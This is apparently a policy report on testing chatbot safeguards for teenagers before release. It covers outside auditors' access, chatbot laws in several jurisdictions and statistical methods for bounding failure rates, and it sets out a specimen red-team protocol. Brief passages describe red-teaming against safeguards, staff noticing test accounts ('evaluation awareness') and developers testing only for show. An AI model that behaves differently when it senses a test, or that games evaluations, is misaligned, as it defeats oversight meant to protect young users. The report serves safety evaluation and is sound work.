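The Institute tested the old version of ChatGPT for a month before the new one launched. It published its findings about the new version seven weeks after teenagers began using it. The Institute has asked OpenAI for access before and after each release. Developers can currently refuse such access unless a law requires them to admit outside auditors.

Outsiders also see only the parent's inbox. If no alert arrives there, the classifier may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have dismissed them, the link may not have been active yet, or the email may not have been delivered. The reviewer may have been right to dismiss them. Staff who saw nearly the same story from several new accounts could have guessed that the accounts belonged to testers, a human version of evaluation awareness. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by checking its records for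 the test accounts. It has started to publish evaluations of how its models treat under-18s, but the Institute found no figures on how well individual features such as the alerts work.

Outside testers also can't stop the product from changing. OpenAI released the teen features one by one over more than four weeks, so two testers using the same prompts in August and September may have been testing different versions. Repeating the study now would test the current version, so it can't confirm or refute the original result. A developer, however, can keep an old version and test it alongside the new one.

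Outside testers also lack the permission that a bounty gives its participants. Adults who register as 13-year-olds give a false age, and a tester who keeps asking for help with an attack looks just like a user the company should ban. Terms of service commonly forbid both, so a company that dislikes the findings has grounds to close the accounts and could threaten legal action. Losing an account harms a prolonged test more than a short one, because it can erase weeks of history that the testers then have to rebuild.

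Permission would also protect people who have no part in the test. OpenAI reports credible threats to the police, so a tester who convincingly plays a school shooter could cause officers to be sent to a real address. A developer running the same test can mark the account in advance, let the alert go through every internal step, and stop it before anyone calls the police.

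## What laws and regulators require before release

The Youth AI Safety Institute could ask OpenAI for access before a launch but could not require it. A law could require it, and legislators have passed several sets of chatbot rules since 2025. These rules can be compared on whether developers must test their safeguards before release, how long the tests must last, whether they must include long conversations, and who must run them. As of December 2026, the EU, California and Washington State set no minimum length for chatbot tests. EU guidance comes closest, with a suggested period of four working weeks, but it mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and other large-scale dangers.

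### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to such models. The Code of Practice is one way to comply. It is voluntary, as CSET explains, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply another way.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) promise to carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, including tests of how well its safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. They must also submit a report on the results before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

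Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code adds that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". It gives this as an example of adequate time, so a developer could justify a shorter period for a familiar test. OpenAI reportedly spent one week on GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk evaluations, about a quarter of the 20 days. The 20 days include design and analysis, so testers may spend much less than four weeks attacking the model.

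Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only the definition of manipulation mentions multi-turn interactions, and it concerns attempts to sway large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gradually confirms one person's paranoia.

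Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, and the Code lists public mental health among the examples to consider. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that emotional harm is not. In tests by Arif and colleagues, for instance, replies to simulated children declined most steeply in smaller or older models. A developer that did accept mental health as a systemic risk would have to evaluate it as rigorously as weapons risks. This is probably the strongest basis in current European rules for prolonged testing for harm to users, but it depends on the developer's own judgement.

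The Code also applies to models and only indirectly to products. Testers must match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it similar tools. Parental alerts, age estimates and human review are part of the product, so a signatory could follow the Code without testing them.

Samwald and colleagues require independent outside evaluators as well as qualified internal teams. The developer must give outside evaluators adequate time, access and information, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs without their permission. A developer can go without outside evaluators if an early search finds nobody qualified, or if the new model closely resembles one already judged safe and scores no higher on standard capability benchmarks.

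The exemption for similar models could be risky for personality updates like GPT-4o's in April 2025, because capability benchmarks don't measure personality. The exemption doesn't cover a model with known differences in behaviour that could materially raise a systemic risk. Whether such an update qualified might therefore depend on whether the company counted its testers' unease as a known difference.

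### California's SB 243 and Washington's HB 2225

The first US laws written for chatbots cover "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but it may well cover a general assistant that people confide in.

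Under SB 243, a companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and the operator must publish its details. The law doesn't require the operator to test whether the protocol works, so a company can comply with a sensible protocol that nobody has tested in conversations longer than ten messages, although someone who is harmed could sue.

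A July 2025 draft of the law would have required regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. DLA Piper (2025) listed audits in its summary of the signed law, but the enacted text does not require them.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That count will be a poor measure of safety because it leaves out what else the chatbot wrote. The law's only provision for long conversations is that, at least every three hours, operators must tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human.

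Washington's HB 2225 takes a similar approach. Jones Walker's *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 24 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as a companion chatbot law in Oregon, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The text of the law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), bars an operator from deploying a companion chatbot without a working protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders. The operator must also remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine.

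In the opening findings of HB 2225, Washington legislators warn that these chatbots can sustain "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive conversations" that may influence what users believe and do. HB 2225 does not require operators to test such conversations, but it may encourage them to. Operators must use "reasonable" methods to identify people at risk, and a company with no test results would struggle to show in court that its methods were reasonable.

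### Adam's Law

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called an earlier version an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

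From 1 July 2027, the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to complete a documented risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot to under-18s. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of the harms the law covers, including severe psychological harm, and describe the methods used. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. Operators will therefore find it hard to avoid some testing before release, although how much the word "any" requires is open to dispute.

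An update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have needed an assessment under that definition, even though the model kept its name. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes the assessments as annual, but the enacted text ties them to releases and substantial modifications, so a company that substantially modifies its model every ten weeks would need them much more than once a year.

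The law doesn't specify how long the tests must last or how many turns they must include. It deals with long use mainly by limiting it. By default, a child's sessions can last no more than one hour each and two hours a day in total, and the chatbot may not draw on memories of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and over, an operator may switch memory on by default if it has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its child safety measures. The law gives limits on multi-turn conversations as an example of such a guardrail.

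This law addresses the weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. It doesn't explicitly require long-conversation tests, but an operator would need them to know whether such guardrails work.

Those tests are still needed despite the time limits, because a teenager who sends a message every 36 seconds gets through 100 exchanges in an hour, and parents can lift the limits. The restriction on memory also exempts information needed to keep a child safe, so operators could keep using notes like OpenAI's safety summaries, whose benefits appear only across several sessions.

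Under Adam's Law, an operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Because the crisis line alone is enough, the law doesn't guarantee the parental alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute waited for in its tests.

Operators must also undergo independent child safety audits. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the auditor reports on whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law, and certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents would not see it. An auditor can complete the audit without talking to the chatbot, so a company that faithfully followed a weak testing policy might pass.

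### Laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than a set amount of computing power. MultiState (2025) describes it as largely a transparency law. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. They must also report on their assessments when they release a new model. The developer decides which tests to run, how long they last and who carries them out. The threshold applies to a single incident, so no number of separate suicides after months of conversation would reach it.

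From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California, the threshold is $500 million in revenue, and the law covers OpenAI and Anthropic, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. The audits are not tied to releases, so a developer could replace a model several times between audits.

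California is also setting rules for the auditors such laws depend on. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argues that SB 53 and the EU AI Act both rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. He helped found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and saw platforms give researchers access, then withdraw it when no law prevented them. His point about self-assessment fits SB 53 well but is less accurate for companies that sign the EU Code. Those companies must use outside evaluators, although they appoint the evaluators themselves and can sometimes claim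 an exemption.

### China's rules

China's rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI products that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 shows the approach, but the final rules may differ in detail.

The draft required providers to carry out a security assessment when they launched such a service, when new technology changed it significantly, and when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers had to do the assessment themselves and send the report to the provincial regulator. The assessment had to cover, among other things, how long people used the service and how the provider recognised and responded to users at high risk. The service also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

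The draft set no length for the assessment. Its user thresholds are still useful, because a revenue threshold like SB 53's can miss a small company whose chatbot has a large and vulnerable audience.

### What attorneys general and members of Congress have asked for

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to test models for such replies before release. They also asked them to let independent auditors examine models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Neither California's nor Washington's chatbot law gives outsiders that freedom. The letter has no legal force of its own, but attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, so a company that ignores the letter takes some risk.

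Congress is considering several bills. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) supports two of them: the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act and Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Both would impose a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A court could decide that reasonable steps include testing a chatbot in long conversations before release, but a duty of care doesn't by itself specify how many days the testing must last.

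The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to a testing requirement. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. The bill targets dangers such as weapons and loss of control. The current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

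| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Test before release? | Minimum time | Long conversations | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | Yes, for systemic risks | None; 20 business days as an example | Mentioned only for large-scale manipulation | Developer and, usually, outside evaluators |
| California SB 243 | In force | No; a protocol is enough | None | Break reminders for minors | Nobody |
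| Washington HB 2225 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No; a protocol is enough | None | Hourly notices for minors | Nobody |
| California SB 1119 | Assessment duty starts 1 July 2027 | Risk assessment, in practice with tests | None | Default time limits; guardrails on memory | Operator; auditor checks compliance |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer must report its own assessments | None | Not addressed | Developer's choice |
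| China's rules, as drafted | Final version in force | Security assessment at launch | None | Assessment covers length of use | Provider |
| Attorneys general's letter | Request | Yes, for sycophancy and delusion | None | Not specified | Company and independent auditors |

### A law that fixes a duration

Financial regulation provides one example of a legal minimum for security testing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires major banks, and other financial firms that regulators select, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Hired attackers study which criminals or foreign states might target the firm, then imitate their methods against its live systems. Rules adopted in 2025 require the active attack phase to last at least 12 weeks.

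A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and the regulator follows it from planning to completion. The firm's ordinary defenders don't know, so the testers can also measure how they respond. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can help them past the obstacle so they can test the defences behind it. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the test together, and the firm must produce a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

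Bank tests run for a long time because careful intruders may wait days between steps to avoid detection, and a two-week test would not show whether the bank notices them. Chatbot safeguards that draw on weeks of account history also take a long time to test.

Several other features would carry over well. OpenAI's human reviewers could receive cases from test accounts without knowing they were tests, while a control team made sure that no parent or police officer got a false alarm. If the chatbot's first refusal stopped the testers, the control team could switch that safeguard off so the testers could see whether the classifier or the account monitoring would have caught the attack. A regulator could approve the plan in advance, which would stop the company from choosing only easy cases.

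The schedule for bank tests would not suit chatbot testing before release. A bank test examines systems already in use, so it does not delay their release. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, a new version would have replaced the one being tested before a 12-week attack ended.

The two kinds of test also have different goals. Testers attacking a bank succeed if they reach a chosen target once, so their method is a good fit for testing whether a chatbot can be misused. But twelve weeks of skilled attack would not show how often a chatbot harms ordinary users.

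The financial model suits a periodic examination of the whole product, including alerts, age estimates and human review. These parts may change more slowly than the AI model. Each new AI model would still need a shorter test that includes long conversations before release.

### The case for a legal minimum

The strongest reason for a legal minimum testing period is competition. A company that tests for longer than its rivals may lose customers to them. If every large developer had to test for at least four weeks, none would gain an advantage by testing for only one. Voluntary promises don't have this effect because a company can drop them when it falls behind.

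A minimum testing period would give developers more time to fix serious problems, so managers would be less likely to have to choose between cancelling the launch and accepting the risk.

Nonnecke points out that courts provide remedies only after someone has been harmed, whereas US laws on vehicles and consumer products set safety duties in advance. Belli uses the example of food, for which European law defines what counts as safe and public authorities take samples to check. Both comparisons show that companies can operate under safety standards they didn't write, but neither shows how long a chatbot test should last.

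A fixed testing period would also be easy to verify, because a company can tell whether it has tested for 20 days far more easily than whether its measures are "reasonable". *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation's testimony on the bill, objected to vague duties and called for requirements that are clearly defined, testable and objective, though it did not ask for a minimum duration.

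### Objections and replies

The burden would be heaviest for small companies. Nonnecke answers a similar objection to a duty of care by noting that courts would expect less from a start-up than from a large company. That answer doesn't apply to a fixed minimum, because every company must meet the same one. Even if the computing is cheap, a small firm may struggle to pay for clinicians' time and to get through a month without a new product.

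The EU Code already allows small developers simpler procedures. It would be better to base the testing duty on a product's purpose and number of users than to exempt small developers, because a small companion app can be more dangerous to a lonely teenager than a large general assistant. Legislators could instead give small firms free simulated patients and shared test accounts.

A minimum testing period would also delay improvements. Four weeks of testing would take up 40% of a ten-week update cycle, while people kept using the older version. The delay would be most harmful for urgent corrections. A rule that applied to every change could have forced OpenAI to leave the sycophantic GPT-4o update running for a month.

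The law could let a company restore an earlier version at once and release a safety fix before testing is complete, provided it finishes the tests afterwards. Companies might then call ordinary updates safety fixes, so a regulator would need to see what had changed. The full minimum of testing could apply only to new models and major changes, with fewer long test conversations required for other updates. Developers would still have to monitor the chatbot after launch for failures that appear only in real use.

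The most serious objection is that companies would test for show. A developer could meet a 20-day requirement by running single prompts for 20 days. Staff could also leave the hard cases until the end, or treat the legal minimum as all the testing a model will ever need.

A law could reduce empty testing by specifying what the required testing time must include, such as conversations of 100 exchanges and accounts with several weeks of history. It could also require developers to publish the number of turns, sessions and tester-hours, and let outside testers choose some of the cases. Adam's Law keeps its audits confidential, which makes empty testing harder to expose. Audits would be more useful if the auditor repeated a sample of the conversations and the public could read the results.

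Detailed requirements can become outdated. If a law specified today's test conversations, the tests would soon measure how well models had learned them. Legislators could instead set the duties in the statute and let a regulator revise the conversations each year.

Legislators can also set requirements that no test can show a chatbot meets. In 2025, California's AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, DLA Piper reports. His concern was reasonable, because a developer can use testing to show that a failure is rare but not that a language model is incapable of it.

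A legal minimum also needs a rule about bad results, since a company could otherwise test for a month, find a serious failure and release the chatbot anyway. The EU Code partly does this by requiring signatories that find a systemic risk unacceptable to add safeguards and assess the model again. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures against any child safety risk they identify, but it leaves them to decide which measures are reasonable and sets no maximum failure rate for release.

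## How large a prolonged test must be and when it can stop

Adam's Law leaves operators to decide how rare a failure must be before they release a chatbot. A developer that picks a maximum failure rate then has to work out how much testing would show that its chatbot stays below that rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this problem with a formula that two medical statisticians published in 1983.

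### From one reply to a whole conversation

Suppose each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others. A conversation of n replies then contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The longest experiment on open-weight models ran for 51 replies. If each reply has an independent 0.5% chance of failure, about 23% of conversations that long will contain at least one failure. To reduce that share to 1%, a chatbot could fail on only about one reply in 5,000.

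Real replies are not independent, and the risk of failure changes as a conversation goes on. Testers can avoid both problems by using only whether each conversation contains a failure, as the calculations below do.

### What a clean result proves

If a chatbot fails in a share q of conversations, the chance that N independent conversations are all clean is (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05 gives roughly

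q = 3 ÷ N

If a test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about three divided by the number of conversations. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, so the chatbot could still fail in 1,000 of a million similar ones.

When a model passes a small test without a failure, that is strong evidence against a common failure but almost none against a rare one. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, without a failure 59% of the time. A model with a failure rate of 1% would get through all 520 only about once in 200 runs of the test.

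Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people are exposed. If the roughly 750,000 people who show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning each week had one such conversation each, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 750 failures a week. To show that there was at most one failure a week, testers would need 2.25 million conversations without a failure. Direct testing can hardly support a claim of about one failure in a million, because it would cost too much. VERA-MH's costs imply at most $70 for a conversation of 100 exchanges, so the test could cost up to $158 million for each version of the model, compared with up to $210,000 for the 3,000 conversations needed to support a claim of 0.1%.

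The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other at least three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Sending more prompts of the same kind does not make the test more like real use.

Failures that the judge misses weaken the bound further. If a judge catches 80% of failures, roughly as in the VERA-MH study, a 0.1% bound on the rate of flagged failures becomes a 0.125% bound on the rate of all failures. Spot checks are too small to fix this, because even if clinicians read 300 conversations that the judge passed and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of passed conversations could still contain a failure. It is better to give the judge transcripts with known failures, measure the share it catches, and divide the bound by that share.

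### Why repeating the same personas adds little

A developer could reach 3,000 conversations by running 100 personas 30 times each. But if the chatbot handles one lonely teenager well, it will probably handle her well again, so the later runs add less information. The standard correction divides the number of conversations by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per persona and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same persona. The correlation is 0 if knowing the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if all of a persona's runs have the same outcome. With 30 runs per persona and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 441 independent ones.

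| Design, no failures | Conversations | Worth, if ρ = 0.2 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 personas, once each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 personas, 3 times each | 3,000 | 2,143 | 0.14% |
| 100 personas, 30 times each | 3,000 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 100 personas, 300 times each | 30,000 | 493 | 0.61% |

Ten times as many runs of the same 100 personas hardly improve the result, and no number of runs would provide more information than 500 independent conversations.

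Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the rule of three gives only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which every persona has its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.33% for 100 personas run 30 times each. The 0.68% in the table is therefore cautious, but both figures are well above 0.1%. Developers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because there is nothing to show whether failures cluster. They would have to estimate it from milder failures or from an earlier version that failed more often.

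Repeated runs are still useful for judging a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run per prompt misclassified about 7.5% of prompts for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, while three runs raised agreement with the 20-run result to 95%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to direct extra runs to the prompts most likely to have undetected failures. Testers who do this should exclude the extra runs from the failure rate, because they chose those prompts for being risky.

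### Counting tester-hours

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing if successful attacks arrive at a constant rate. After 3,000 hours without a success, the 95% upper bound on that rate is one success per 1,000 hours. This is not very reassuring for a popular chatbot, because at that rate a thousand people trying for an hour each would produce one success on average.

The assumption of a constant rate fails when testers differ in skill. Suppose 100 people spend 30 hours each, and only one of them can break the safeguard, which takes her 30 hours on average. If her chance of success is the same in every hour, there is about a 37% chance that the 3,000 hours of testing will end without a successful attack.

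It also fails when attackers learn, because their later hours are more productive than their first. Kaur therefore counts a campaign as one trial if the attacker bases each message on the last reply, however many messages it contains. A second trial must start again with a different attacker who has not seen the first one's work.

A failed attack campaign is good evidence only if the same attackers would have beaten a weak safeguard. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team would instead break acceptable models 85% of the time, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. A developer can estimate the team's success rate against unsafe models by having it attack a version with a known weakness. The rate for acceptable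 models is harder to measure because nobody can be sure which models are acceptable.

Published counts often don't fit these formulas. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that in a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked, with the number of attempts depending on difficulty. As a result, neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts can serve as N.

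### Survival curves for the first failure

A survival curve plots the share of conversations still free of failure after each reply, so it shows when failures happen, which the failure rate for whole conversations does not. Medical researchers use such curves to study the time until patients die or relapse, and they use the Kaplan–Meier estimate to account for patients who leave a study early. The estimate suits chatbot tests because some simulated users leave before any failure occurs.

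At each point the tester takes the conversations that are still running and still clean, works out what share of them survives that point, and multiplies the shares together. Here is an invented test that starts with 100 conversations:

| Reply | Running and clean | First failures here | Share surviving this point | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 80 | 8 | 90% | 85.5% |
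| 40 | 50 | 10 | 80% | 68.4% |

Thirty-seven users left between these points. A simple count gives 23 failures in 100 conversations, but the curve shows that about 32% would have failed by reply 40 if everyone had stayed. The risk at each point also rises from 5% to 20%, which a single rate would not show.

The estimate assumes that the users who left faced the same risk as those who stayed, which is doubtful in a test like VERA-MH, where many simulated users quit in frustration. Testers can introduce the same error by cutting off conversations that look dull. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Davidov, Feldman and colleagues study how many times a model must answer the same prompt before it produces something unsafe. Their guarantees hold even if the answers depend on one another, but not if testers change the number of attempts after seeing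 the answers.

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots survival curves for conversations of up to ten turns with small models that accept images. For the original models, the share of conversations still safe often fell below half, while versions trained on multi-turn attacks stayed safe longer. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) reports a median survival of about four rounds for its riskiest adversarial conversations and about eight for the safest. The second figure mainly reflects the study's eight-round limit, because a survival curve can't show what happens after the longest conversation tested.

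A 100-exchange conversation also gives results at 20 and 50 exchanges, so a developer doesn't need a separate set of conversations for each length.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Several groups have tried to estimate rare failures without running millions of conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model may refuse a query on one try but give a harmful answer to it once in a thousand tries. They estimate this probability, p, for every query in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

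Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce a harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but too rough to show that a chatbot meets a threshold. The forecasts also depend on later queries resembling the test queries and on attackers not adapting. The study tested single queries, but a developer could try the same method on conversations by pausing each one at its most dangerous point and generating the next reply a few hundred times.

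*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a given prompt. The researchers sampled replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful ones more often, then corrected for how much less likely the real model was to write them. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They created the unsafe version by altering the model's internal activity, so outside testers can't use the method on a closed commercial model.

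Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. If 10% of prompts produce mildly bad behaviour, 10% of those produce something worse, and 10% of those produce the worst kind, then 0.1% of all prompts produce the worst kind. Each step is common enough to measure with few samples, and the method works on commercial models. They have so far measured only excessively long or repetitive replies, and their artificial prompts don't represent those of real users.

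OpenAI already uses real conversations to forecast a model's behavior before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Williams and colleagues found that public chat collections also gave useful predictions, so people outside OpenAI could try the method. But the new model writes only one reply, so the simulation can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. Eshra and colleagues add that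 the method becomes imprecise for very rare events.

### Release thresholds and stopping rules

A rule that allows no failures at all is simple, but it rejects many good chatbots. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and a chatbot's true rate is 0.02%, five times better. The developer can allow a few failures if it runs more conversations:

| Failures allowed | Independent conversations needed | Chance that the good chatbot passes |
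|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 55% |
| One | 4,750 | 75% |
| Three | 7,750 | 93% |

In each case a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing.

The developer has to choose a row before testing. If it runs 3,000 conversations, sees one failure, continues to 4,750, sees another and continues to 6,300, the number needed when the rule allows two, each step looks like a valid 95% test. But a chatbot at the 0.1% limit then has three chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 9%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns programs that control simulated robots, suggests adding tests only while a pass remains possible. That saves money, but the developer then needs a stricter limit at each step to keep the overall error at 5%. The developer can always safely stop early if the chatbot has already failed the test.

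Retesting after fixes creates the same problem. If five successive versions are all exactly at the 0.1% limit, and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. A developer can compensate by halving the permitted error in each new round. Clean conversations from earlier versions don't count towards the new total.

Showing that a fix worked requires a different test from showing that the new version is safe enough. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

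Kaur sets the threshold for evidence according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. The regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to conclude that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.1% in the same way would take 9,204. How much worse an unsafe release is than a delay is a moral and political judgement, so the people who stand to gain from an early launch shouldn't be the only ones to make it.

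### A specimen protocol

The following protocol is for a major new version of a general chatbot. It combines methods already in use with new proposals, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Element | What the developer does | Existing practice or new |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Lists the harms to users and kinds of misuse to test, including missed alerts and over-refusal | Existing: threat models. New: one list for the whole product |
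| Severity | Critical: gives self-harm methods or dangerous weapons help. Serious: ignores clear suicidal intent or supports a plan based on a delusion. Mild: a cold reply or needless refusal | Anthropic recommends reporting severe and mild cases separately. New: these definitions |
| Personas | Writes 3,000, varying age, language, condition, openness and purpose, and runs each twice | Existing: simulated users, with 100 personas in VERA-MH. New: the scale |
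| Length | Plans 100 exchanges per conversation and draws survival curves | Psychiatrists and engineers have proposed the length. New: as a condition of release |
| Real conversations | Has the new version continue conversations from earlier models | Existing at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Aged accounts | Keeps 180 accounts: 60 empty, 60 with homework, 60 with worsening messages | Outside testers have used older accounts. New: a permanent pool |
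| Attackers | Runs an automated attacker for 48 hours and three separate expert teams for two weeks | Existing for weapons risks. New: each team also attacks a version with a known weakness |
| Threshold | Accepts at most one critical failure in the 6,000 persona conversations, and an upper bound of 1% for serious ones | Existing: tests that can block a launch. New: these limits |
| Over-refusal | Runs 1,000 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, with an upper bound of 2% | Existing: measuring refusals. New: a limit for release |
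| Retesting | Repeats failed cases and adds new personas | Existing: repeating old failures. New: a stricter limit each round |
| Stopping rule | Stops and fixes the chatbot at the second critical failure; passes it only after the full test | New |
| Report | Publishes every round, including failed ones | Existing: system cards. New: the complete record |

With two runs per persona and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1.2, so the 6,000 conversations are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. If the test finds one critical failure, the upper bound on the critical failure rate is about 0.095%, just below the threshold, provided the judge catches nearly all such failures. If it catches only 80%, the developer needs about a quarter more conversations. Clinicians read every conversation flagged as critical or serious, and false alarms don't count as failures.

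If the first version fails, the second round needs about 6,700 conversations and the third about 7,700. After a third failure, the developer should reconsider the design instead of running a fourth round. Personas that share a language or a diagnosis may also fail together, so the true correlation could be higher than 0.2. The developer should therefore publish the result for several values of the correlation.

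The accounts test alerts and human review. If all 60 accounts of one kind produce the alert they should, the upper bound on the rate of missed alerts is 5%. The developer links every account to a test parent at least a day in advance. Reviewers don't know which cases are tests, and a small control team prevents messages from reaching the police. If the developer keeps a permanent pool of accounts, it can test a new model without waiting six weeks for them to build up a history, although an older model will have written the earlier replies.

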